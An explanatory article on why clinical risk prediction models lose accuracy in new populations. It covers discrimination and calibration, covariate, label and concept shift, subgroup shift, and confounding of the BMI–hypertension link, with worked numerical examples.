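# Confounding and subgroup shift in clinical risk prediction

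## What does a clinical risk model learn, and what can change when it is moved?

A clinical risk model is a formula or computer program that uses a patient's recorded data to estimate the probability of a disease or event. The data may be a few items, such as age, blood pressure and family history, or hundreds of entries in an electronic record. A diagnostic model estimates the chance that a patient has a disease now, and a prognostic model estimates the chance of a later event, such as death within five years in a woman with early breast cancer. Doctors use the result to decide whom to test, treat, refer or watch more closely. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* that there are more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19, but that very few models of any kind reach routine practice.

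A sepsis alert is a typical example. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, and patients who get fluids and antibiotics early die less often. The alert program reads the hospital record at short intervals and computes a score. When the score passes the hospital's chosen threshold, a warning appears on the clinician's screen. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that 731 US hospitals were using one such commercial model, the Epic Sepsis Model, in August 2025.

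Developers build a risk model from the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. X denotes the predictors, and Y denotes the outcome, which is 1 if the disease or event occurred and 0 if it did not. Training adjusts the model until its output is as close as the data allow to P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome among patients with predictor values X. The trained model therefore summarizes associations in one population, such as the patients of a single hospital or the members of a single insurer. Some of these associations come from biology, while others come from how the hospital keeps its records or from the lives of the people who go there. Ordinary training does not distinguish between them.

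### Measures of performance

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

A model's AUC depends only on how it ranks patients, so a model can have a high AUC and badly wrong probabilities. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although every woman would appear to be at very low risk.

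Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. Of patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10% should have the outcome. In 894 women from a later study, ADNEX had a high AUC of 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. Recalibration, which adjusts the predicted probabilities to match the outcomes in a new population, can correct this kind of error. The usual method keeps patients in the same order of risk, so it cannot improve discrimination.

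A yes-or-no decision also needs a threshold. For ADNEX, clinicians often recommend 10%, with more extensive surgery for women at or above it, and this amounts to accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Three further measures describe what happens at a threshold:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 women with malignant tumours, or 95%.
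- Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model leaves unflagged, here 296 of 460, or 64%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, here 414 of 578, or 72%.

Sensitivity and specificity are conditional on the true outcome, which nobody knows when the score appears. A doctor looking at an alert needs the positive predictive value, which depends heavily on how common the disease is.

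### One alert, two disease frequencies

Take an alert with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and run it on 1,000 patients in each of two hospitals.

| | Hospital where 5% have the disease | Hospital where 20% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 50 | 200 |
| Correct alerts (80% of them) | 40 | 160 |
| Patients without the disease | 950 | 800 |
| False alerts (10% of them) | 95 | 80 |
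| Share of alerts that are right | 40 of 135, about 30% | 160 of 240, about 67% |

The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × frequency) / [sensitivity × frequency + (1 − specificity) × (1 − frequency)]

When a disease is rare, most patients don't have it, so there are many who can trigger false alerts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated a model at three hospitals around Boston, where sepsis occurred in 3.3% of 31,951 stays. The model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, but only 14.5% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis, or about six false alerts for each true one.

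The hospitals in the table differ only in how common the disease is, but real hospitals differ in other ways too. When Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each of four health systems to give a sensitivity of 60%, the positive predictive value ranged from 13% to 26%. The system with the least sepsis did not have the lowest value, because specificity also varied.

Such differences can be found only through external validation, which means testing a model on patients from a population other than the one it was trained on. Internal validation uses patients from the training population. It can expose overfitting, where a model has fitted chance patterns in its training data, but it cannot show how the model will perform elsewhere. One good external result does not establish that a model will perform well everywhere. Collins and colleagues expect performance to vary between places and periods,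 and they object to calling any model "validated" as if that were permanent.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution of predictors and outcome, P(X, Y), factors as either P(X) × P(Y | X) or P(Y) × P(X | Y). Researchers name the common types of shift after the factor that changes between populations.

In covariate shift, P(X) differs between populations while P(Y | X) stays the same. *Directed acyclic graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling* (Piccininni, Konigorski and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Suppose a second population has more carriers, but the risk among carriers is the same in both populations, and so is the risk among non-carriers. A model from the first population then gives correct probabilities in the second.

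Label shift means that P(Y), the frequency of the outcome, differs while P(X | Y) stays the same. Piccininni and colleagues' other predictor, a high level of tau protein in the spinal fluid, fits this case because it is a consequence of Alzheimer's disease. A memory clinic sees more Alzheimer's than a general practice does, yet the share of Alzheimer's patients with high tau could be the same in both. The two hospitals in the table also differ by a label shift. Sensitivity and specificity are the same at both, but the chance of disease after an alert is 30% at one and 67% at the other.

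The two shifts therefore affect different performance measures. Van Amsterdam (2025), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, showed that sensitivity, specificity and AUC depend on P(X | Y), so a pure label shift changes calibration but not these measures. Calibration depends on P(Y | X), so a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated under a pure covariate shift, provided the new patients have no predictor values that were missing from training. Its AUC can still change. For example, if a model predicts heart attacks and strokes from age and diabetes, diabetes can't help it rank patients in a diabetes clinic, where everyone has the condition. The AUC may well fall there, even though 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% still have a heart attack or stroke.

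Van Amsterdam looked for this pattern in 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models. Prognostic models mostly predict from causes, and diagnostic models mostly from effects such as symptoms, so the AUC of prognostic models should be less stable. As predicted, the variance of the relative change in AUC was about eight times as large for prognostic models. However, only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models. The data also had no usable figures on calibration, so that half of the prediction remains untested.

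Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), so that patients with the same recorded predictors have a different risk in the new population. One source is treatment. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026), a study of recurrence in patients whose bowel cancer had spread to the liver, cites differing standards of care between centres, along with unrecorded factors such as genetic changes in the tumour. Another source is the definition of the outcome. When the criteria for sepsis moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction, some patients changed from cases to non-cases though their condition was the same. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found that a single model's discrimination varied substantially with the definition used.

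These terms overlap. A label shift also changes P(Y | X), as the alert example shows, so a change in P(Y | X) is not enough to identify the cause. The right remedy depends on the cause. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators notice that the inputs are distributed differently there and apply the standard correction for covariate shift, which gives more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones. This barely helps, because the second hospital's monitoring equipment is different and gives different readings for the same patient. The remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

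Butler and colleagues consider mixed shifts more common than not in healthcare. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, describe almost every real shift as an unknown mixture of all three types. They measure the total effect by the shift gap, which is performance in the new population minus performance on unseen patients from the training population. A negative gap means the model performs worse in the new population.

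### Subgroup shift and averages

A population is also a mixture of groups. Gardner and colleagues write the training population as a weighted sum of group distributions and the new population as another sum with different weights. Subgroup shift is this change in weights. In the extreme case, a group had zero weight in training, so the model has no direct evidence about it.

An average performance figure weights each group by its size, so a model can do badly in a small group without changing the average much. At the Boston hospitals, overall sensitivity was 62%, but among patients under 34 it was 35%. The model missed 35 of the 54 sepsis cases in that group, which made up only 5% of all sepsis cases. If another hospital had the same sensitivity at each age, but half its sepsis cases were in patients under 34 and half in patients over 69, its overall sensitivity would be 51%, with no change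 in the model or in any patient's risk.

Tuttle and colleagues' figures also show that groups can fare badly in different ways. In the youngest group the AUC was 0.87, slightly above the overall 0.86, so the model ranked these patients well, but few of them reached the threshold used for all ages. Among patients over 69 the AUC was 0.75, and almost a third of the stays without sepsis triggered an alert. Lowering the threshold for the young might help them, though it would cause more false alerts, but changing the threshold for the old would not improve the model's weaker ranking of them. The difference in ranking is hard to see in the overall AUC, partly because many of the patient pairs used to calculate it compare an old patient with a young one. Sepsis was ten times as frequent in the oldest group as in the youngest, so age alone helps to rank those pairs.

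### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Shift types describe what changed in the data, but explaining why it changed requires a causal account. The simplest tool for this is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect.

A confounder is a variable that influences both a predictor and the outcome, and so creates or distorts the association between them. In Van Amsterdam's example, smoking causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer. People with yellow fingers get lung cancer more often because more of them smoke, even though yellow fingers don't cause cancer. In other cases the predictor does affect the outcome, and the confounder makes that effect look larger or smaller, as income and access to care may do for the effect of body mass index on hypertension.

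Two other types of variable in a causal diagram, mediators and colliders, look similar in a table of correlations. A mediator is a step on the causal path between two variables. Blood pressure is a mediator between obesity and stroke because obesity raises blood pressure and high blood pressure causes strokes. A collider is a common effect, with two arrows pointing into it. If two unrelated diseases both lead to hospital admission, admission is a collider. The diseases will then tend to be associated among inpatients, because a patient without the first must have been admitted for some other reason, which could be the second. A model trained only on hospital records can learn such associations even though they do not exist in the general population.

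To estimate the effect of losing weight on stroke, an analysis must adjust for confounders, but adjusting for a mediator or a collider can bias the answer, as *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature* explains. For prediction, any variable that improves the result is useful, whatever its causal role, according to *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*.

A model may rely on a confounded association and still predict well where it was trained. Yellow stains on the fingers, for example, would help identify people at high risk of lung cancer for as long as the links between smoking, stains and cancer held. Scrubbing the stains off would protect nobody, but the model is not meant to predict the effect of scrubbing. For prediction, confounding matters mainly when the confounder's distribution or its effects change. If smokers switched to a product that left no stains,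 a model that relied on stains would fail to identify them as high risk.

A model that predicts lung cancer from stained fingers can become inaccurate when the proportion of smokers changes, even if tobacco stains and harms people exactly as before. People with clean fingers include non-smokers and smokers without stains. In a town with more smokers, the unstained smokers make up a larger share of this group, so clean fingers go with a higher risk than the model learned. Stains and lung cancer also become more common. As Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Shift Happens*, a change in one common cause can therefore produce covariate, label and concept shift together.

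If smoking status is recorded and used as a predictor, a model can estimate separate risks for smokers and non-smokers, and a larger share of smokers is a covariate shift that it can handle. Without that information, smoking is a hidden confounder, and the model must predict risk from tobacco stains alone.

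## How do income, access to care and lifestyle confound the link between body mass index and hypertension?

Body mass index (BMI) is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres, and a BMI of 30 or more counts as obesity. Hypertension is high blood pressure. Doctors write blood pressure in millimetres of mercury (mmHg) as the systolic pressure, when the heart contracts, over the diastolic pressure, when it relaxes. Many studies put the threshold for hypertension at 140/90, but US guidelines have used 130/80 since 2017.

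Hypertension is more common in heavier people, and clinics record height and weight routinely, so BMI is an obvious predictor. Part of the association is causal, and the rest comes from confounding.

### How much a higher BMI raises blood pressure

*Association of Body Mass Index With Blood Pressure* (Linderman, Lu and colleagues, 2018) analysed measurements from 1.7 million Chinese adults aged 35 to 80. Systolic pressure was 1.37 mmHg higher for each extra unit of BMI. Adjusting for age, sex, income, education, occupation, province, smoking, drug treatment and a few other characteristics reduced this to 1.15 mmHg. *Blood pressure in relation to general and central adiposity*, a survey of 500,000 Chinese adults, excluded people on blood pressure drugs and found a difference of about 16 mmHg for 10 units of BMI.

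A single slope only approximates the relationship between BMI and blood pressure. *Association between body mass index and blood pressure levels across socio-demographic groups* reports that, in pooled Peruvian surveys, average systolic pressure was 5.8 mmHg higher at a BMI of 25 than at 20, but only 1.9 mmHg higher at 40 than at 35.

Researchers can adjust survey results only for factors the survey recorded. Mendelian randomization gets around this limit by using genes. People inherit a random selection of their parents' gene variants, and some variants tend to make people heavier, so researchers compare the blood pressure of people who carry more of these variants with that of people who carry fewer. Income cannot change anyone's genes, so it is much less likely to distort this comparison. Gatua, Chen and colleagues (2026) set out three conditions for the method in *The effect of genetically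 predicted higher adulthood body mass index*. The variants must be associated with BMI, nothing may influence both the variants and blood pressure, and the variants may affect blood pressure only through BMI.

The second condition can fail because parents shape their children's home environment as well as passing on genes. Brumpton, Sanderson and colleagues therefore also compared siblings, whose genetic variants differ only by chance, using data on 61,008 siblings from Norway and the UK (*Avoiding dynastic, assortative mating, and population stratification biases in Mendelian randomization*, 2020).

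| Method | Extra risk of high blood pressure per unit of BMI, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison | 2.63 (2.54 to 2.72) |
| Ordinary comparison within families | 2.42 (2.30 to 2.54) |
| Genetic comparison of unrelated people | 1.59 (1.34 to 1.83) |
| Genetic comparison within families | 1.13 (0.04 to 2.21) |

The genetic estimate for unrelated people is 40% below the ordinary one, which suggests considerable confounding. The interval for the genetic estimate within families runs from almost no effect to nearly the ordinary figure, so it is too wide to show how much. The ordinary estimate hardly fell within families, so the main confounders are probably not things siblings share, such as their childhood home. Adult income, work and habits differ between siblings and could still be responsible.

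Gatua and colleagues note that genetic studies of this question do not all agree. *Assessing the Causal Role of Body Mass Index on Cardiovascular Health* estimated that each additional unit of BMI raised systolic pressure by 0.79 mmHg in 17-year-olds, which was not clearly different from the estimate from ordinary regression.

Trials provide more direct evidence, because they change people's weight and measure the effect on blood pressure. *Weight loss and blood pressure lowering with GLP-1 receptor agonists* (Nardone, Kugathasan and colleagues, 2026) pooled 37 trials of semaglutide and similar drugs, with 50,171 participants. Compared with placebo, the drugs reduced weight by 10.1% and systolic pressure by 4.9 mmHg. Across the trials, each additional 1% of weight loss was associated with a further 0.37 mmHg fall in systolic pressure. The paper also cites a 2003 meta-analysis by Neter and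 colleagues, in which diet and exercise lowered systolic pressure by about 1 mmHg per kilogram lost.

The blood pressure benefit of weight loss fades as people regain the weight. *Long-Term Effect of Weight Regain Following Behavioral Weight Management Programs* combined 84 studies. At the end of the programmes, participants weighed 2.2 kg less than the comparison groups and had a systolic pressure 2.1 mmHg lower. For each kilogram they regained, the difference in systolic pressure shrank by 0.45 mmHg.

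For someone who is 1.67 m tall and weighs 100 kg, one unit of BMI is about 2.8 kg. The drug trials therefore imply a fall of about 1.0 mmHg per unit of BMI, and the regain figure implies 1.3 mmHg, both close to the slopes in the Chinese survey. The 2003 figure implies 2.9 mmHg. It may be higher because diet and exercise also lower blood pressure independently of weight, for example through lower salt intake. Randomization removes confounding by income, but it does not guarantee that a treatment acts only through weight. The drugs, too, may lower blood pressure apart from weight loss, by making the kidneys excrete more salt and improving blood vessel function.

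An effect of roughly 1 mmHg per unit is therefore a reasonable estimate, and it is hard to doubt that some effect exists.

### Income and education

Some of the figures below come from NHANES, a US government survey that combines interviews with physical examinations. *Does Lifestyle Information Improve Hypertension Prediction?* (Benymon, 2026) used data on 8,024 adults from 2017 to March 2020. Benymon counted people as having hypertension if their blood pressure was at least 130/80 or they were taking drugs for it.

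| | With hypertension (4,311) | Without hypertension (3,713) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 57.7 years | 39.8 years |
| Mean BMI | 31.2 | 28.3 |
| College graduates | 22.1% | 28.4% |
| Median moderate activity per week | 150 minutes | 225 minutes |
| Current drinkers | 66.6% | 75.6% |
| Former drinkers | 24.3% | 13.7% |
| Current smokers | 18.5% | 17.2% |
| Former smokers | 27.7% | 16.8% |
| Trouble sleeping | 34.1% | 22.1% |

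The groups differ by 18 years in age, which could account for much of the difference in the other rows.

Socioeconomic status is the clearest confounder, because there is evidence that it affects both BMI and blood pressure. In *Understanding the consequences of education inequality on cardiovascular disease*, Carter, Gill and colleagues (2019) used gene variants associated with years of schooling to estimate that BMI mediates 18% of the effect of education on coronary heart disease, and systolic pressure 21%. Family background probably inflates such estimates. *Educational attainment, health outcomes and mortality* compared siblings and found that more education still lowered BMI and systolic pressure, but the effects were about half as large.

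Obesity and hypertension can be only slightly more common among people of lower socioeconomic status. Ordovas, Rios Insua and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian network model for predicting cardiovascular risk*, modelled 205,087 health assessments of Spanish workers. Obesity prevalence was 19.2% in the lowest of three socioeconomic groups and 16.7% in the highest, while hypertension prevalence was 15.5% in the lowest and 14.7% in the highest. These figures could hide a steeper gradient because everyone had a job, two-thirds were men, and socioeconomic status was measured as an average for each worker's postal code.

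In rich countries, lower income is generally associated with more obesity, more strongly among women than among men. In many poorer countries, obesity is more common among the better-off. Confounding by income in those countries could hide part of the effect of BMI on hypertension, because heavier people would also have better medical care.

Income could also be partly a mediator, if obesity reduces what people earn. Income at 50, for example, may be partly a result of weight at 30, whereas income in childhood can only be a confounder of the effect of adult BMI. *Effects of body mass index on relationship status* examined the effect of BMI on income in UK Biobank, a study of about 500,000 British adults, but the within-family genetic estimates were too imprecise to settle the question. For education, Brumpton and colleagues found that an apparent effect of BMI disappeared when they compared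 siblings.

### Access to care

Access to care affects blood pressure mainly through treatment, which changes how steeply blood pressure rises with BMI. Linderman and colleagues divided their participants into more than 22,000 overlapping subgroups. Systolic pressure rose by 0.8 to 1.7 mmHg per unit of BMI in 95% of the untreated subgroups, but by only 0.2 to 0.6 mmHg in 95% of the treated ones. BMI therefore predicts measured blood pressure less well where more people receive blood pressure drugs.

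Access to care is also a confounder if the clinics that treat hypertension also help people control their weight. It also affects who gets a diagnosis, since clinics can't record hypertension in patients they never examine.

Treatment is hard to adjust for because people take blood pressure drugs as a result of having high blood pressure. Adjusting for a consequence of the outcome can bias the estimated effect of BMI, and the 1.15 mmHg estimate from the Chinese survey is adjusted for treatment. But ignoring treatment misses people whose hypertension is controlled by drugs. In NHANES, 903 of the 4,311 people with hypertension had normal readings while taking drugs. If only the readings counted, the frequency of hypertension would be 42.5% instead of 53.7%.

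### Diet, activity, alcohol, smoking and stress

Diet is a confounder because processed food is often high in both calories and salt, and salt raises blood pressure at any weight. Diet can also raise blood pressure by causing weight gain, but that is part of the effect of BMI, not confounding. Benymon cites a 2023 analysis of the same NHANES data, in which Huang and Huang found that demographic factors contributed more than nutrition to predictions of hypertension. That result does not measure how much diet confounds the effect of BMI.

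Physical activity helps control weight and lowers blood pressure directly, which makes it a confounder. It can also be a mediator, because people who gain weight may exercise less, and a survey taken at one point in time can't distinguish these two roles. In Ordovas and colleagues' model, an obese man over 44 who sleeps little and has anxiety has a 46% probability of hypertension if he is inactive and 34% if he is active. However, the model has no direct link from age to hypertension, so part of this difference may be due to age.

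Alcohol raises blood pressure and contains calories, yet in NHANES people with hypertension were less likely to be current drinkers and more likely to be former ones. Older people drink less, and some people stop because they are ill. Benymon measured each association after accounting for the risk predicted from age, sex, race, education, income and body measurements. The correlation between former drinking and hypertension fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

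Former smoking followed nearly the same pattern, falling from 0.13 to 0.01. Smokers tend to weigh less than non-smokers, and people often gain weight when they quit. If smoking also raises blood pressure, it makes the effect of BMI look smaller than it is, because some of the thin people in the comparison are smokers. Low education also harms health partly through smoking, so adjusting for smoking removes some of the confounding by socioeconomic status.

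Stress can raise blood pressure and can lead people to eat more and sleep badly. The NHANES analysis had no measure of stress. The closest item was trouble sleeping, which kept more of its association after adjustment than the other habits did (its correlation fell from 0.14 to 0.08). Trouble sleeping may be a sign of stress, but it can also be a mediator, because obesity can obstruct breathing at night and so raise blood pressure.

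The Spanish data include diagnosed anxiety. For an obese, inactive man aged 44 to 54 who sleeps little, Ordovas and colleagues estimate a 46% probability of hypertension with anxiety and 37% without. They warn against treating the links in their model as causal. A diagnosis of hypertension can make people anxious, and people who see a doctor often have more chances to receive both diagnoses.

### An invented example with two income groups

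Suppose income is the only confounder, and obesity raises everyone's risk of hypertension by 15 percentage points. Half of people with low incomes are obese, and the risk in this income group is 55% for those who are obese and 40% for those who are not. A quarter of people with high incomes are obese, and the corresponding risks are 40% and 25%. The table shows 4,000 people, half of them with low incomes.

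| | Obese | Hypertension among the obese | Not obese | Hypertension among the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income (2,000) | 1,000 | 550 | 1,000 | 400 |
| High income (2,000) | 500 | 200 | 1,500 | 375 |
| Total | 1,500 | 750 (50%) | 2,500 | 775 (31%) |

The difference in risk between obese and other people is now 19 points, although obesity adds 15 points to anyone's risk. The other 4 points come from confounding, because two-thirds of the obese people have low incomes, compared with 40% of the others.

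A model that sees only obesity will learn the risks in the bottom row. It is perfectly calibrated in this population. Now take 4,000 people of whom 90% have low incomes:

| | Obese | Hypertension among the obese | Not obese | Hypertension among the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income (3,600) | 1,800 | 990 | 1,800 | 720 |
| High income (400) | 100 | 40 | 300 | 75 |
| Total | 1,900 | 1,030 (54%) | 2,100 | 795 (38%) |

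The model still predicts hypertension in 50% of obese people and 31% of others, for a total of 1,601 cases when there are 1,825. Its error is larger for people who are not obese (7 points) than for those who are (4 points). The actual gap between the two groups has shrunk to 16 points because almost everyone in this population has a low income, so income confounds the comparison less.

### When the effect itself differs

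The example assumes that obesity adds the same risk at every income, but better care may also weaken the effect of BMI. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, simulated this with two groups of primary care patients. The higher-resource group has regular follow-up and good access to healthy food. Patients in the lower-resource group travel further to clinics and see a doctor less often. The researchers chose the numbers to be realistic and did not estimate them from patients:

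- Higher-resource group: mean BMI 25, systolic pressure = 110.4 + 1.0 × BMI
- Lower-resource group: mean BMI 27, systolic pressure = 100.0 + 1.4 × BMI

The average blood pressure is 135.4 mmHg in the higher-resource group and 137.8 mmHg in the other. A model fitted to the higher-resource group would predict an average of 137.4 mmHg in the other group, which is almost right. But it would predict 145.4 mmHg at a BMI of 35, where the true average is 149.0, and 130.4 mmHg at a BMI of 20, where the true average is 128.0. These errors nearly cancel out in the average, but the predictions are too low for the heaviest patients, who have the highest blood pressure. Adding a constant to every prediction would not correct these errors.

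Quintero and colleagues used the simulation to show how hard it is to attribute a difference between groups to separate causes. The lower-resource group's average blood pressure is 2.4 mmHg higher, and its average BMI is 2 units higher. With the higher-resource group's slope, BMI accounts for 2.0 mmHg of the difference, which leaves 0.4 mmHg to attribute to worse care or other circumstances. With the lower-resource group's slope, BMI accounts for 2.8 mmHg, which is more than the whole difference, so the group's other circumstances seem to reduce blood pressure by 0.4 mmHg. Both calculations are correct, and collecting more data would not settle which one to use.

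In real data, the slope of blood pressure against BMI varies by at least this much. When Linderman and colleagues grouped their participants by one characteristic at a time, nearly all the groups had slopes between 1.0 and 1.9 mmHg per unit of BMI. The exceptions were participants in Tibet, at 0.56, and people on blood pressure drugs, at 0.34.

### Adjusting for a confounder and using it as a predictor

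An analyst can adjust for income by averaging the risks over the invented population's two equal-sized income groups. If everyone were obese, 47.5% would have hypertension, compared with 32.5% if nobody were, so the true causal effect of obesity is 15 percentage points.

These adjusted figures would be wrong for a risk model whose only input is obesity. Of the obese people who actually live there, 50% have hypertension, because more of them are poor.

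Adding income as a predictor still helps in this example. Income contains information that obesity does not, and including it raises the AUC from 0.59 to 0.63. It also makes the predictions stable, because the risk at a given income and obesity status is the same in both populations. A variable that neither adds information nor stabilizes predictions does not belong in a risk model, even if it is an important cause of the outcome.

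Benymon tested whether lifestyle data add information in this sense. The baseline models used age, sex, race and ethnicity, education, income relative to the poverty line, weight, height, BMI and waist size. A second set added 11 items on physical activity, alcohol, smoking and sleep. Benymon used five types of model, from logistic regression to several methods based on decision trees. It trained them on 7,221 people and tested them on the remaining 803.

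The baseline AUC was between 0.804 and 0.810. Adding the lifestyle data changed it by −0.0028 to +0.0002, and all five confidence intervals included zero. Calibration hardly changed either. Age alone gave an AUC of about 0.78, while the lifestyle items alone gave 0.63 to 0.65. The lifestyle items therefore carry some information about hypertension, but most of it overlaps with the information from age, income and body measurements.

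Among the 5,697 adults who were not taking blood pressure drugs, the AUC for measured pressure rose in all five models, by up to 0.018. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because only two of the five intervals excluded zero, without correction for multiple comparisons, and the test group had only 566 people.

The study is good evidence that these lifestyle items add little to how well a model ranks US adults by risk when it already has age, income and body measurements. It does not test whether lifestyle data keep a model calibrated where people drink, smoke or exercise differently, because the training and test groups were random parts of the same survey and so had the same mix of habits. That would require testing the models in a population with different habits.

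## Why does a change in a hidden confounder break a model?

In the invented income example, the model became miscalibrated because more people had low incomes, even though income and obesity affected each person's risk as before. Whether a change in the mix of patients makes a model miscalibrated depends on which variables cause which. Van Amsterdam distinguishes three cases. In each, one variable's distribution differs between populations, while its effects on the other variables stay the same.

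### Three causal structures

| What differs between populations | P(Y given X) | P(X given Y) | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The predictors X, which cause the outcome Y | Same | Changes | Holds | Can change |
| The frequency of the outcome Y, which causes the predictors X | Changes | Same | Fails | Holds |
| A third variable Z, which causes both | Changes | Changes | Fails | Can change |

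The first case is typical of prognosis, such as predicting a heart attack from age and cholesterol. This is a covariate shift, so a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated. If the model is wrong for some patients, its average error depends on how common those patients are. Discrimination can change because it depends on P(X | Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) / P(Y), which includes P(X).

The second case is typical of diagnosis, such as recognizing a stroke from a brain scan. This is a label shift, so sensitivity, specificity and AUC stay the same. Calibration depends on P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y) / P(X), so the correct risk for a given scan changes with the frequency of strokes.

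In the third case, Z is a confounder. Prashant, Khatami and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, write the risk at given predictors as an average over the confounder's possible values:

P(Y | X) = sum over z of P(Y | X, z) × P(z | X)

The first factor stays the same in every population, but the second changes, because when a value of Z becomes more or less common overall, it also becomes more or less common among patients with the same X. In the first income population, two-thirds of the obese people had low incomes, so their risk was 2/3 × 55% + 1/3 × 40% = 50%. In the second, 95% of them had low incomes, so their risk was 54%.

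P(X | Y) changes for the same reason. If a clinic flagged people for hypertension using obesity alone, sensitivity would rise from 49% in the first population to 56% in the second, and specificity would fall from 70% to 60%. The AUC would hardly change (0.59 and 0.58), so a validation study that reported only the AUC would not reveal the problem.

In van Amsterdam's version of this case, the predictor has no effect of its own on the outcome, just as yellow fingers do not cause lung cancer. Obesity does raise the risk of hypertension, but the conclusion is the same. In *Adapting to Shifts in Latent Confounders using Observed Concepts and Proxies*, Kusner, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues likewise start from the point that neither the covariate-shift nor the label-shift assumption holds when a hidden confounder shifts.

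### How well does the evidence support the first two cases?

Van Amsterdam simulated a prognostic and a diagnostic model in three settings that represent screening, general practice and a hospital. In the prognostic simulation, the average risk is 9% in screening and 33% in both general practice and the hospital, but risk varies less among the hospital's patients. A model that predicts each patient's true risk is perfectly calibrated in all three settings, but these risk distributions imply an AUC of about 0.70 in screening, 0.65 in general practice and 0.61 in the hospital.

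The diagnostic simulation uses a test result that averages 0 in people without the disease and 1 in people with it. The disease affects 20% of people in screening, 33% in general practice and 50% in the hospital, and the AUC is 0.76 in all three settings. A result of 0.5 is equally likely with and without the disease, so the correct probability for a person with that result is the local frequency of the disease. A model from the screening setting gives that person 20% in every setting.

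The simulation illustrates the mathematics but cannot show whether real models fit either case. Van Amsterdam tested this by comparing published cardiovascular models, measuring the relative change in the part of the AUC above 0.5, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.74 counts as −20%. The variance of this change differed roughly eightfold between prognostic and diagnostic models (95% interval 3.4 to 15.1).

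This result agrees with the theory but is weak support for it. Only 16 of the 1,170 validations were of diagnostic models, and they covered just 11 models, so one or two unusual results could change the variance a great deal. The statistical test also treats validations as independent, although many models had more than one. Diagnostic models could have had more stable AUCs for other reasons, such as larger validation studies or more similar patients, and the analysis does not adjust for these.

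Many real models also combine causes and effects. A model for diagnosing heart attacks may use chest pain, an effect, and age, a cause. Van Amsterdam notes that in reviews of diagnostic tests, sensitivity and specificity vary with how common the disease is, which a pure label shift would not produce. The framework also assumes that the population has no direct influence on the effect variable. Better treatment at one hospital would break this assumption, even in the first case.

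Under this framework, a prognostic model's lower AUC in a validation study may only mean that the new patients are more similar to one another, but a clear change in its calibration needs an explanation. Van Amsterdam adds that if discrimination and calibration are both stable, the two populations probably did not differ enough to test the model.

### How pooling populations can reverse an association

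The third case may explain two puzzling results in machine learning. The first is that methods designed to withstand shifts often do no better than ordinary training. The second comes from 16 prediction tasks. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) found that models with access to every variable did better in new populations than models restricted to causes of the outcome. Reddy and colleagues attribute both results to hidden confounders. If a hidden confounder shifts, even the relationship between the recorded causes and the outcome is unstable, and a variable with no effect on the outcome can improve predictions by carrying information about the confounder.

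They illustrate this with a simple linear model:

X = 0.3U + noise

Y = X − 2U + noise

Raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit, while the hidden confounder, U, raises X slightly and lowers Y a lot. For example, in a country where richer people are heavier, wealth (U) could raise BMI (X) a little and lower blood pressure (Y) through better medical care. The numbers are illustrative.

The model trains on two equally large populations, in which U averages −2 and +2. For illustration, set the variance of U within each population, and of each noise term, to 1. The slope of the best straight line is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. Within either population, this gives:

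- variance of X = 0.3² × 1 + 1 = 1.09
- covariance of X and Y = 1.09 − 2 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.49
- slope = 0.49 / 1.09 = +0.45

The slope is below the true effect of 1 because U also varies among people in the same population. In the pooled data, the gap between the two averages raises the variance of U from 1 to 5:

- variance of X = 0.3² × 5 + 1 = 1.45
- covariance of X and Y = 1.45 − 2 × 0.3 × 5 = −1.55
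- slope = −1.55 / 1.45 = −1.07

Y rises with X in each population but falls with X in the pooled data, a reversal called Simpson's paradox. In the example, heavier people have higher blood pressure within each region, but people in the richer region are, on average, heavier and have lower blood pressure. A model without region as an input attributes the difference between regions to weight.

| Average U | Average X | Average Y | Pooled model's prediction at the average X |
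|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (training) | −0.6 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| +2 (training) | 0.6 | −3.4 | −0.6 |
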